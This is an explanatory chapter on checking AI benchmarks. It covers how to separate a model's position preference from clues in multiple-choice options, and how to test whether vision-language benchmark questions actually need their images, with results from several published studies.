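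## Separating a preference for a position from clues in the options

An options-only score above chance can come from clues in the options or from a position habit, a model's tendency to choose an option for its place in the list. If the correct answer is A in 29 percent of four-option items, for example, a model that always answers A scores four percentage points above chance. An auditor needs to know which of the two produced the score, because shuffling the options removes the advantage of a position habit but leaves clues in their text intact.

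### How moving the key changes a score

Researchers first measured models' preference for a position with the question visible. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on three benchmarks. In one experiment, they moved the correct answer to every MMLU question to the same position and scored the models again. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the models.

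| Model | Original order | Every key at A | Every key at B | Every key at C | Every key at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |
| Falcon-40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |

Llama 30B scored 14 points below GPT-3.5-turbo with the options in their original order, but 3 points above it when every correct answer was moved to A. The models' preferences for particular letters followed no clear pattern, and even models of different sizes from the same family, trained on the same data, favoured different letters.

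To express the imbalance as one number, the researchers took the standard deviation of a model's recall across positions, which they call RStd. Recall for a position is the share of items the model gets right when the correct answer is in that position. RStd is 0 if recall is the same for every position. On MMLU with the options in their original order, RStd was 8.5 points for Llama 30B and 5.5 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

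A model that often answers B may favour the letter B or the second position in the list. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with GPT-3.5-turbo. When they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, the model's RStd on MMLU barely changed, at 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, RStd fell to 1.0. They concluded that the letters were the main cause. But removing the letters also changes how a model has to answer, and it raised RStd for Llama 2 13B from 7.5 to 9.6.

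Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, seems to respond more to an option's position than to its label. When Ovcharov hid the questions and labelled the options with Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits, the model chose the first option 9 or 10 percent of the time with each type of label. The type of label did affect how often it chose the last option, which ranged from 31 to 48 percent. An auditor rarely needs to know whether a model prefers a position or a label, because the corrections below remove both preferences.

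Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, searched each item for an order of the options that made the model answer correctly and one that made it answer wrongly. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4 scored 92 percent with the normal order, 84 percent with the worst orders and 97 percent with the best. The older InstructGPT scored 64, 25 and 99 percent.

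Such gaps are weak evidence of a position preference, because random answers produce them too. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways. A model that guessed at random each time would almost always be right in at least one order and wrong in at least one, so its gap would be close to 100 points even though it favoured no position.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that an option's position breaks the tie when a model is uncertain between two or three options. The gap was larger on tasks where the models made more errors, which fits this explanation. For over 94 percent of the order-sensitive items, the models' answers also indicated that more than one option could be highly probable, though this would be more informative with the figure for stable items as a comparison. Taking a majority vote over ten random orders raised InstructGPT's accuracy by 1 to 8 points and GPT-4's by at most 2.

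### How PriDe corrects for a letter preference

Running every item in several orders is expensive. Zheng and colleagues therefore proposed PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", which measures the preference on a few items and then corrects the rest. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is the product of two parts, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the letters sum to one:

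*P*(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option shown with that letter)

The prior is the model's preference for the letter regardless of content, and the belief is how likely the model finds the option itself. PriDe estimates the prior and divides it out:

1. Take a small share of the items, such as 5 percent. Rotate the options of each one so that every option appears once with every letter. A four-option item needs four orders.
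2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over these orders. Each option has now contributed once to each letter's average, so the beliefs add the same amount to all the averages. Any remaining difference between letters comes from the prior.
3. Convert the averages back into probabilities that sum to one, and average the results over the sampled items.
4. Run each remaining item once in its normal order. Divide each letter's probability by the prior for that letter, and choose the letter with the largest result.

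Suppose a two-option item offers copper and glass. With copper as A, the model gives A a probability of 0.80 and B 0.20. With glass as A, it gives each letter 0.50. Averaging logarithms amounts to taking the square root of the product:

prior(A) ∝ √(0.80 × 0.50) = 0.632

prior(B) ∝ √(0.20 × 0.50) = 0.316

The rescaled priors are 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B. On a new item, the model gives A and B probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. Dividing these by the priors gives 0.90 for A and 1.20 for B, so the corrected answer is B.

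PriDe doesn't need the right answers. Running 5 percent of the items four times and the rest once takes 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 times as much computation as an ordinary run. With this setup, PriDe reduced RStd on MMLU from 8.5 to 3.6 for Llama 30B and from 5.5 to 2.8 for GPT-3.5-turbo, and raised accuracy by an average of 1.2 points over the 20 models. But RStd rose from 4.1 to 5.7 for Llama 2 70B, possibly because the preference varied between items, while PriDe applies the same prior to all of them.

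PriDe also uses the probability of the first token (word or part of a word) that a model produces. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that work based on first tokens does not examine the written answer, and argues that instruction-tuned models choose more robustly than first-token results suggest. When a model reasons at length before it names a letter, the letter's probability likely reflects little more than what the model has just written. PriDe is therefore mainly of historical interest for the leading models, but showing each option once in each position remains useful.

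### Accuracy, stability and balance

A model's answers can change with the order of the options even if it has no favourite position. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, therefore measured the flip rate and RStd as well as accuracy. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model doesn't choose the same option in every rotation. RStd, as before, measures whether accuracy depends on the position of the key. They pooled RStd over all rotations, so that every question appears with its key in every position.

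They tested GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,140 MMLU questions and 1,172 from the harder part of ARC. The table shows some of the MMLU results. In the two-stage method, the model first answers without seeing the options and then matches its answer to one of them.

| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | Flip rate (%) | RStd (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct answer | 84.5 | 22.5 | 0.4 |
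| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 81.8 | 20.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, two-stage | 81.6 | 12.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, two-stage with a text-similarity program doing the matching | 46.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct answer | 59.1 | 54.7 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning first | 65.6 | 53.3 | 0.8 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on more than a fifth of the questions when the options were reordered, but it was almost equally accurate wherever the correct answer was placed. Reasoning nearly eliminated Llama's imbalance but left its answers about as unstable as before. The two-stage method made GPT-4.1 mini more stable without a significant change in accuracy. With the similarity program, the answers never changed because neither step depended on the order of the options, but more than half of them were wrong or could not be scored.

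Hanna and Feng also found that RStd can be misleading when computed from a single option order. They had models rate each option separately, without showing its position, and the original MMLU order still gave an RStd of 3.2 for GPT-4.1 mini. One cause was that 41 questions had a correct answer such as "all of the above", which was option D in 37 of them. Such options are hard to judge alone, which lowered accuracy on questions whose correct answer was D. Removing the 41 questions raised that accuracy from 77.4 to 82.6 percent. An imbalance measured in the original order may therefore come from the questions rather than from a preference for a position.

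All four models are small, and commercial services can return different answers to identical requests, so some flips may be noise. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that stronger models' answers were much more stable. Shuffling the answer options on the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, changed the outcome on 0.5 to 6.2 percent of items for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, compared with 25 to 30 percent for small models. The small models' changes went about equally in both directions, which again suggests instability rather than a preference for a position.

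Large models still have position habits. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the key-moving experiment with newer models and reported the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions. For DeepSeek-V4 on MMLU, the difference was 8.1 points when the model answered directly and 1.5 when it was prompted to think step by step. With the same step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2 had a difference of 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese. The Chinese test had 1,425 questions in each position, so the 20.8-point difference is very unlikely to be chance. Li and colleagues call models with extended reasoning nearly immune, but they tested only two such models, both from DeepSeek. An auditor should therefore check each model in the language and with the prompt that the evaluation uses.

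### An audit of a Ukrainian judges' exam

Ovcharov's study of a Ukrainian exam applies these ideas to options-only accuracy. In July 2024, the commission that selects Ukraine's judges published all the questions and answers for a written test of candidates for the appeal courts. The study uses 11,990 of these items, each with four options. It is a single-author preprint, and Ovcharov also released the items, the models' answers and the code. A second, independently written extraction program confirmed the correct answer for 98.4 percent of the items.

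In one item, the question is which acts a person under 14 may perform alone. The correct answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows that the Civil Code uses the term "minor" transactions can prefer the correct answer without seeing the question.

Before testing any language model, Ovcharov measured how well simple rules do:

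| Rule | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25.0 |
| Always choose A | 28.9 |
| Choose the longest option | 27.8 |
| Choose the option with the most words | 30.1 |
| Choose the shortest option | 25.3 |
| Choose the only option found in Ukrainian legislation | 12.8 |

Position and length therefore reveal little about the key. The last rule tests whether the examiners copied the keys from statutes and invented the distractors. A program searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws for the first twelve tokens of each option. In 19.6 percent of the items, exactly one option had a match, and that option was the key in 65.1 percent of these, so the rule picks the key in 12.8 percent of all items (0.196 × 0.651).

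Ovcharov concludes from this below-chance score that copying doesn't explain the options-only results, but the score counts every undecided item as an error. If the program guessed on those items, which make up 80.4 percent of the total, it would score 12.8 + 0.804 × 25 = 32.9 percent, more than any other rule in the table. Another check compared models' accuracy on items whose keys appear word for word in a statute with their accuracy on the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better on the copied keys and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the others, but with fewer than 200 items neither difference was clear. Copying may therefore explain part of the options-only results.

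In the main test, Haiku 4.5 saw each item's options without the question, in eight random orders to cancel out any preference for a position. It got 38.3 percent right overall, and its correct answers were concentrated in certain items. It was right in all eight orders on 1,419 of the 11,990 items. Guessing would get an item right all eight times with probability 0.25⁸, or about 1 in 66,000, so the expected number of such items by chance is about 0.2.

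Haiku was also wrong in all eight orders on 3,517 items, or 29 percent, compared with 10 percent expected from guessing. It evidently favored some distractors consistently over the key. A model can therefore respond strongly to the content of the options and still get many items wrong.

Ovcharov then removed every item that Haiku answered correctly in at least five orders, which guessing would achieve 2.7 percent of the time. Ovcharov also removed a few items for which Haiku gave too few readable answers. This left 8,128 items, or 67.8 percent of the exam, for testing other models. No human took the options-only test, so the study can't show whether a Ukrainian lawyer would do as well as the models without seeing the questions.

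### Subtracting what a position habit would earn

The other models saw each of the 8,128 items once, in the printed order, so a position habit could raise or lower their scores. Let *q*ⱼ be the share of a model's answers that fall on position *j*, and *g*ⱼ the share of items with the key in that position. If the model's choice has nothing to do with the options' content, the probability that it chooses *j* on an item whose key is at *j* is *q*ⱼ × *g*ⱼ. Adding this up over the four positions gives the score that the habit alone would earn:

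expected score = *q*₁*g*₁ + *q*₂*g*₂ + *q*₃*g*₃ + *q*₄*g*₄

The keys were at A, B, C and D in shares of 0.290, 0.245, 0.241 and 0.223. Llama 3.1 8B chose A on 92 percent of the items, almost never chose B, and chose C on 7 percent and D on 1 percent:

0.92 × 0.290 + 0.00 × 0.245 + 0.07 × 0.241 + 0.01 × 0.223 = 0.286

With unrounded shares the result is 0.287. The model's observed score was 0.292, so only 0.005 remains for the content of the options. Without the correction, the model would appear to have found clues in them. GPT-5.6 spread its answers almost evenly:

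0.24 × 0.290 + 0.27 × 0.245 + 0.27 × 0.241 + 0.22 × 0.223 = 0.250

Haiku scored 0.515, an excess of 0.265 over what its position preference alone would score. Ovcharov calculated this excess for 18 other models. It was at least 0.08 for four of them and at most 0.031 for the other 14. The table shows those four, with three more models for comparison.

| Model | Most frequent choice | Observed score | Expected from habit | Excess |
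|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | B and C (27% each) | 0.515 | 0.250 | +0.265 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | A (28%) | 0.493 | 0.253 | +0.240 |
| GPT-5.4 | B (32%) | 0.349 | 0.244 | +0.105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | D (42%) | 0.320 | 0.238 | +0.081 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | B (59%) | 0.274 | 0.243 | +0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | A (92%) | 0.292 | 0.287 | +0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | B (44%) | 0.204 | 0.247 | −0.043 |

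DeepSeek V4 Pro strongly favours B, which is the correct answer slightly less often than average, so this preference lowers its score. The correction matters more on tests where the correct answers are unevenly spread across the positions. Tests written by language models are likely to be uneven, since *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that nearly all of the models it studied placed the correct answer at D too rarely.

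When the keys are very unevenly distributed across positions, however, the formula can count knowledge as a preference for a position, because a model's choices also reflect the keys it has correctly identified. Suppose the key is at A in 70 percent of the items and at each of the other three positions in 10 percent. A model that gets everything right chooses the positions in exactly those proportions, so its expected score is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, and its excess is only 0.48. On the judges' exam, the same calculation gives 0.252, so close to the chance level of 0.25 that the problem is negligible.

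### Forcing the key into every position

The evaluator can avoid this problem by showing each item four times without the question, with the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn and the distractors in their usual relative order. A model that always chooses the same letter gets the item right in exactly one of the four versions. More generally, if the content of the options doesn't affect the model's choice, its accuracy with the correct answer at *j* equals the share of the time it chooses *j*. These shares add up to one, so the mean of the four accuracies is exactly 0.25, however strong the model's preference for a position is.

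A sum above one therefore shows that the model uses the content of the options to find the key, and a sum below one shows that it is drawn to the distractors. With *k* options and a sum *S*, the chance-adjusted score introduced for options-only tests is (*S* − 1) / (*k* − 1). Ovcharov ran the test on 400 of the items that had passed the filter:

| Model | Accuracy gap between best and worst position | Sum of the four accuracies | Mean, with 95% interval | Chance-adjusted score |
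|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.180 | 1.085 | 0.271 (0.239 to 0.304) | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.528 | 1.427 | 0.357 (0.325 to 0.389) | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.085 | 2.009 | 0.502 (0.461 to 0.542) | 0.34 |

Nova Pro's sum is slightly above one, but the interval around its mean includes 0.25, so it may have used only position. Sonnet 4.6 has by far the strongest position preference, with 12 percent accuracy when the correct answer was at A and 65 percent when it was at D. Its sum is well above one, so it also uses the content of the options. GPT-5.6 has almost no position preference and makes the most use of clues in the options. The strength of a model's position preference therefore doesn't show whether it uses such clues.

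The sum doesn't distinguish legal knowledge from a superficial clue such as an option's style. The test also takes four runs per item, while the habit correction takes one. An evaluator with many models could apply the correction to all of them, then force the key into each position only for those with a clear excess.

The wording of the prompt didn't explain the results. Across five prompts on the same 400 items, GPT-5.6 scored between 46 and 52 percent without the question, Sonnet 4.6 scored between 31 and 34 percent, and Nova Pro stayed near chance. Telling Sonnet to think step by step raised its accuracy without the question from 34 to 39 percent, but that difference could be random variation. With the question visible, the same instruction raised its accuracy from 74 to 81 percent, which was a statistically clear gain.

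### What filtering and rewriting achieved

The filter removed items that Haiku 4.5 could guess, as intended, but it left items that a stronger model could guess. Haiku scored 20.4 percent on the remaining items, which is below chance because the filter had kept many items on which Haiku preferred a distractor. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5 percent on the same items.

The filter did find items whose options contain clues that other models can use too. In a sample of 200 rejected items, eleven of twelve other models scored between 52 and 79 percent without the question. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which almost always answers A. GPT-5.6 scored 79 percent on these items, so removing them lowered its accuracy without the question, but much of that accuracy remained.

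Ovcharov suggests that stronger models will keep finding clues that the filtering model missed. Among eleven models, those that scored higher with the question also tended to score higher without it, but this relationship depends mostly on GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The study used one exam and one filtering model, so it shows only that such a filter can fail. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies, but didn't test this.

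Ovcharov rewrote the distractors, replacing them with the correct answers to other questions from the same field of law, matched for type and length, so that every option was a true legal statement. On 197 items, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 38.6 to 16.8 percent when it saw only the options, and from 79.2 to 74.6 percent when it also saw the question. An options-only score so far below chance means that the options still contain a clue, which now points away from the key. For example, choosing distractors that resembled the question made them similar to one another and left the key as the odd one out.

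Sonnet's preferences are less useful for guessing the answers on the rewritten set than on the original, though Ovcharov calls the two sets equally exploitable because a test-taker could avoid the option that Sonnet prefers. If Sonnet's choice is right 16.8 percent of the time, a random choice among the other three is right (100 − 16.8) / 3 = 27.7 percent of the time. That is only slightly better than the 25 percent expected by chance, whereas following Sonnet on the original items gives 38.6 percent. The rewriting still failed to produce a neutral test.

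In another experiment, Sonnet 4.6 wrote new distractors, and a second model checked that they were wrong. Sonnet then scored 38.1 percent without the question, compared with 27.4 percent on the original versions of the same 113 items. This is close to the controlled comparison missing from the evidence on whether model-written distractors add clues. The higher score is what we would expect if they do, but 113 items are too few to establish the difference, and the new items had also been filtered.

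### Whether the models remembered the exam

The questions and answers had been public since July 2024, before the strongest models finished training, so these models might have recognised the options from memory. Ovcharov used GPT-4o as a control because its training data reportedly end in October 2023. GPT-4o scored only 0.012 above what its position preference alone would give. But it is also a weaker model, so the small difference could reflect a lack of exposure to the questions or a lack of ability.

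In a more direct test, the model had to reproduce one distractor that was hidden from it. The examiners invented the distractors, so a model can't work out their exact wording from knowing the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 8.6 percent of them almost word for word, GPT-5.4 6.4 percent and GPT-4o 1.0 percent. But GPT-4o refused most of the requests, and it got 5.1 percent right when it answered. If GPT-4o really had never seen the exam, then models can guess some distractors from the other options, and the newer models' scores may reflect little memorization.

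Gemini and GPT-5.4 were also no better at finding the key on items whose distractor they had reproduced. For Gemini, the difference was −3 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −20 to +14. Even a gain of 14 points on 8.6 percent of the items would add only about 1.2 points to the overall score, far less than Gemini's excess of 24 points. A model may still remember a key but not the distractors. The test also did not include GPT-5.6, which had the largest excess.

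### An exam whose options reveal nothing

The Swiss law exam mentioned earlier is LEXam, a benchmark made from exams at the University of Zurich. Its options only refer to statements in the stem. Ovcharov tested GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on its 1,655 four-option items. With the question visible, GPT-5.6 scored 80.8 percent and Sonnet 64.2 percent. Without the question, both scored 22.8 percent (95 percent interval 20.8 to 24.9), just below the 25 percent expected by chance.

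Ovcharov attributes this to the format, because an option such as "i and iii" contains no information about the law. The choice of distractors probably matters too. In *LEXam*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) used a program to draw them at random from all the incorrect combinations, and balanced the position of the key. A person writing such options by hand might offer "i and ii", "i and iii", "i and iv" and "ii", with "i and iii" as the key. A test-taker could then infer from the repetition that statement i is probably true and rule out the last option without reading the question. Options that only refer to the stem can therefore still contain clues, so a test that uses them needs the same check.

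## Checking image questions with the image removed

A question about an image should require looking at the image. To check this, an evaluator removes the image, keeps the question and any answer options, and measures how often the model is still right (the no-image accuracy).

### The first visual question answering data

A model could guess many of the answers in early datasets without the image. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) examined VQA, a set of about 614,000 questions that online workers had written about photographs. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41 percent of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39 percent of those beginning "How many". Always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" was correct 87 percent of the time. The workers could see the photograph while they wrote, so they mostly asked about things it showed,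 such as a clock tower. Researchers call such links between a question's wording and its answer language priors.

Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the whole dataset would not remove these priors, because the answer to "Is there a clock" could still nearly always be "yes". Goyal and colleagues therefore balanced the individual questions. A worker saw a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and picked one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. A model that sees only the question gives the same answer for both photographs, so it gets at least one wrong.

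The balance is not perfect, because workers found no suitable photograph for 22 percent of the questions (for example, few bananas are any colour but yellow), and about 9 percent of the new photographs had the same answer as the originals. At these rates, 100 original questions produce 178 items, and a model that knew the best single answer to each question could get about 107 of them, or 60 percent, right without any images.

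A text-only model trained on the old data scored 48.2 percent on the old test and 41.4 percent on the balanced one. The winner of a 2016 competition, which also saw the images, fell from 60.4 to 54.2 percent. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to exploit language priors. The competition winner's lead over the text-only model hardly changed (12.2 points on the old test, 12.8 on the balanced one). The images contributed about the same amount on both tests, but the higher scores on the old test obscured how small that amount was. When both models were trained on the same quantity of balanced data, the lead widened to 14.6 points.

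### Measuring the gap

The procedure for current vision-language models, which accept both images and text, has four steps.

1. Run every item with its image and again without it, keeping the question, options, prompt and scoring rule the same. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark, does this and adds a third run with the image but no question.
2. In both runs, count right answers, wrong answers, refusals and empty replies separately.
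3. Compare the no-image accuracy with chance and with the best constant answer, such as "no" every time or option C every time.
4. Report both accuracies and the gap between them, along with the number of items the model got right only with the image and only without it.

Refusals and empty replies can badly distort the result. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a trial run of five models on 4,751 questions. GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply 79 percent of the time without images and 38 percent of the time with them. Counting these as errors could make the questions look more dependent on the images than they are. Leaving them out is not much better, because only 805 questions had usable replies from GPT-5.5 both with and without images, and these are not a random sample. A limit on reply length had cut off some long answers, so an evaluator who finds many empty replies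 should first try a higher limit.

Solved examples in the prompt can also help a model answer without the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) gave text-only language models the questions from MMMU, a test of college-level subjects with images. Qwen1.5-72B scored 21.4 percent without examples, about the same as random guessing, and 42.4 percent on the same questions with two examples. The lower score therefore didn't show that the questions needed images.

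A model may also give the same answer to every question. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), several models answered "no" to all 300 questions of a balanced yes/no test when the image was missing, and so scored 50 percent. Repeating one answer can even produce a perfect score. One multiple-choice task in a 3D-reasoning test from October 2026 asked for the volume of an object made of unit cubes, and the correct answer was always the third of five options. Without images, Gemma 4 31B chose the third option every time and scored 100 percent.

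Some tests depend on their images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open-weight models got 40 to 69 percent of the basic questions right with the image, but only 5 to 9 percent without it.

A high score without the image doesn't show that the model ignores the image when it has one. Balanced pairs like those of Goyal and colleagues test this more directly. As with the minimal pairs for word overlap, the figure to report is the share of pairs for which the model gets both answers right.

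### Prior knowledge and regularities in the test

A model can answer without the image for two reasons. It may know the answer from pretraining, its training on large amounts of text. For example, "What is the capital of Nebraska?" can be answered without a map, and most people could estimate the height of a refrigerator they can't see. Or the answers in the test may follow a pattern that a model can learn. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang et al., 2025) gives examples from two tests of spatial understanding. In VSI-Bench, which uses videos of rooms, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, which uses photographs, some questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

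Prompting a model without the image mostly reveals the first kind of success, because the model hasn't had a chance to learn the pattern. Brown and colleagues propose a Test-set Stress-Test to measure the second kind. It resembles the hypothesis-only baseline for entailment but works without separate training data, which many image benchmarks lack.

1. Remove the images and split the test's questions at random into five equal parts, called folds.
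2. Train a text-only model on the questions, options and answers of four folds. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B, a small open language model.
3. Score the trained model on the fifth fold, which it has not seen.
4. Repeat until every fold has been the unseen one, and average the scores over all questions.
5. Subtract the score that the same model gets without this training.

On a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. On a question with a numerical answer, the model gets partial credit for coming close. For example, a model trained on four folds of VSI-Bench can learn to answer "2" to the counting questions in the fifth, which is exactly right for more than half of them.

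| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, untrained | Qwen2-7B, trained on the other folds | Gain | GPT-4o accuracy without images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not reported |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

The large gains on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench show that their answers follow patterns in the text. Both benchmarks use questions generated from templates, which makes such patterns more likely. On MMMU, training on the other folds didn't help, yet GPT-4o got 52.3 percent right without images, even with refusals counted as errors. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to pretrained knowledge. That knowledge could include the test items, because a model that had memorised MMMU would produce the same two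 results.

Prompting a model without training it can make two benchmarks look equally free of textual cues when they are not. MMStar was built by giving eight language models candidate questions without images, discarding those that more than two models answered correctly, and selecting 1,500 of the rest by hand. The untrained Qwen2-7B scores 24.2 percent on MMStar, where chance is 25 percent, and 25.5 percent on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Training raises its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench.

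Small gains are hard to interpret. The gain on MMMU is −0.7 when measured by the probability the model gives to the correct answer, but +5.4 when measured by the accuracy of its top choice. The gain on CV-Bench varied between about 13 and 18 points when Brown and colleagues repeated the procedure. Random folds can also put questions about the same room in both the training and test parts, which gives the model an advantage. Keeping all questions about a room in one fold reduced the gain on VSI-Bench only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of the gain doesn't depend on this overlap.

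The gain shows what a model could learn from the test's own answers. An ordinary model never sees those answers, but it can learn the same patterns from training data made with the same templates. When Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without it (from 25.9 to 44.7). Almost all of the apparent progress in spatial understanding was therefore possible without seeing the video.

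### Telling contamination from training in the format

Comparing a vision-language model's score without images to the score of its base language model may reveal contamination. On MMMU, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8 percent with images and 43.6 percent without them, while its base language model scored 25.7 percent. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* treats the 17.9-point gap between the two scores without images as a sign that test items had leaked into the multimodal training data.

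The paper's results suggest a second cause. With two solved examples in the prompt, the underlying language model scored 35.1 percent, which cuts the difference to 8.5 points. About half of the apparent leakage may therefore have come from further training reducing refusals or badly formatted answers. The comparison is fairer if each model gets the prompt that suits it best.

### Pruning VSI-Bench

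Brown and colleagues also tried to repair VSI-Bench by removing questions with predictable answers. They wrote a filter for each question type, based on statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. Nearly all dishwashers are about 90 centimetres in their longest dimension, so a model can answer a question about a dishwasher's size without the video. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, and the rest form VSI-Bench-Debiased.

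On the remaining questions, the trained LLaVA-Video-7B's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average. For Cambrian-S, another model for spatial questions, the gap grew from 19.2 to 26.0, compared with 19.4 for random removal. The gap changed much less for models that had already scored low without the video, as one would expect if they had not learned the patterns.

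Pruning also changed what the test covers. The filters removed 86 percent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2 percent of the easy ones, which helped raise the share of easy questions among all direction questions from 22 to 55 percent. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable, and Brown and colleagues released the pruned one as a separate test. They had not repeated the stress test on it, so new patterns may have appeared.

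An automatic version of the pruning, which removed the questions that a simpler statistical model predicted best, widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. But there is no single correct set of questions to remove. The questions selected by the simpler model and by the trained language model had only 68 in common out of 1,132.

A test can instead rule out textual cues by design. *TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) asks the same question with the same five options about every image, so the text cannot predict which answer is right. The images are computer-generated patterns of three equally common types, and two of the options are never correct, so a model that cannot see the images can expect to score at most 33.3 percent. On the easiest level, seven models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 12 and 33.3 percent with the images. Stronger models have since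 replaced these seven. However, such a test measures only one narrow ability.

### Describing images that do not exist

When a model is asked about a missing image, its reply may point out the problem, guess, or describe an image anyway. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, use the term "mirage" for a description of a missing image that expresses no doubt. To measure how often models produce mirages, they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions (for example, "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?") in 20 categories. They sent each question without an image and didn't mention that it was missing. GPT-5 then classified each reply as a mirage unless it pointed out the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

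The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90 and 100 percent for most of them. These rates may somewhat overstate how often the models invented descriptions, because the judge counted any answer as a mirage unless it admitted the image was missing or showed doubt. Even a one-word guess that described nothing would count.

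Many of the replies were nevertheless very detailed. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and said that a crowd contained exactly 98 people. When asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both with textbook features. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind, and it named diseases far more often than normal findings. The prompt in that experiment falsely stated that the message had one attachment, so the test resembles a failed upload more than a forgotten one.

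A fluent visual description is therefore no evidence that a model has seen an image. The model can write the same kind of text from what such images usually show, and a description that fits the question will often fit the real image too. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from the ReXVQA benchmark. On held-out questions, it did better than the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. It also wrote explanations comparable to the reference ones without seeing the X-rays. Because it had learned from the benchmark's own training questions, its score reflects regularities in ReXVQA more than knowledge of radiology.

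Better evidence that a model uses the image comes from details the question gives no reason to expect. An evaluator can check whether the model reports these details correctly, or change them in the image and see whether the description changes. The model's written reasoning cannot replace these checks.

### Accuracy without images in current benchmarks

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six benchmarks with and without images. Their "mirage score" is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. They report that the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average. The table gives results for three of the models on three of the benchmarks, with no-image accuracies calculated from the paper's counts of correct answers. MedXpertQA-MM tests medical knowledge, and MicroVQA tests the interpretation of microscope images. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of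 MMMU that already excludes questions text-only models could answer.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Gap (points) | With images, cleaned test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 28.1 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 18.4 | 68.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 36.4 | 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 21.6 | 41.1 |
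| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 16.7 | 39.1 |
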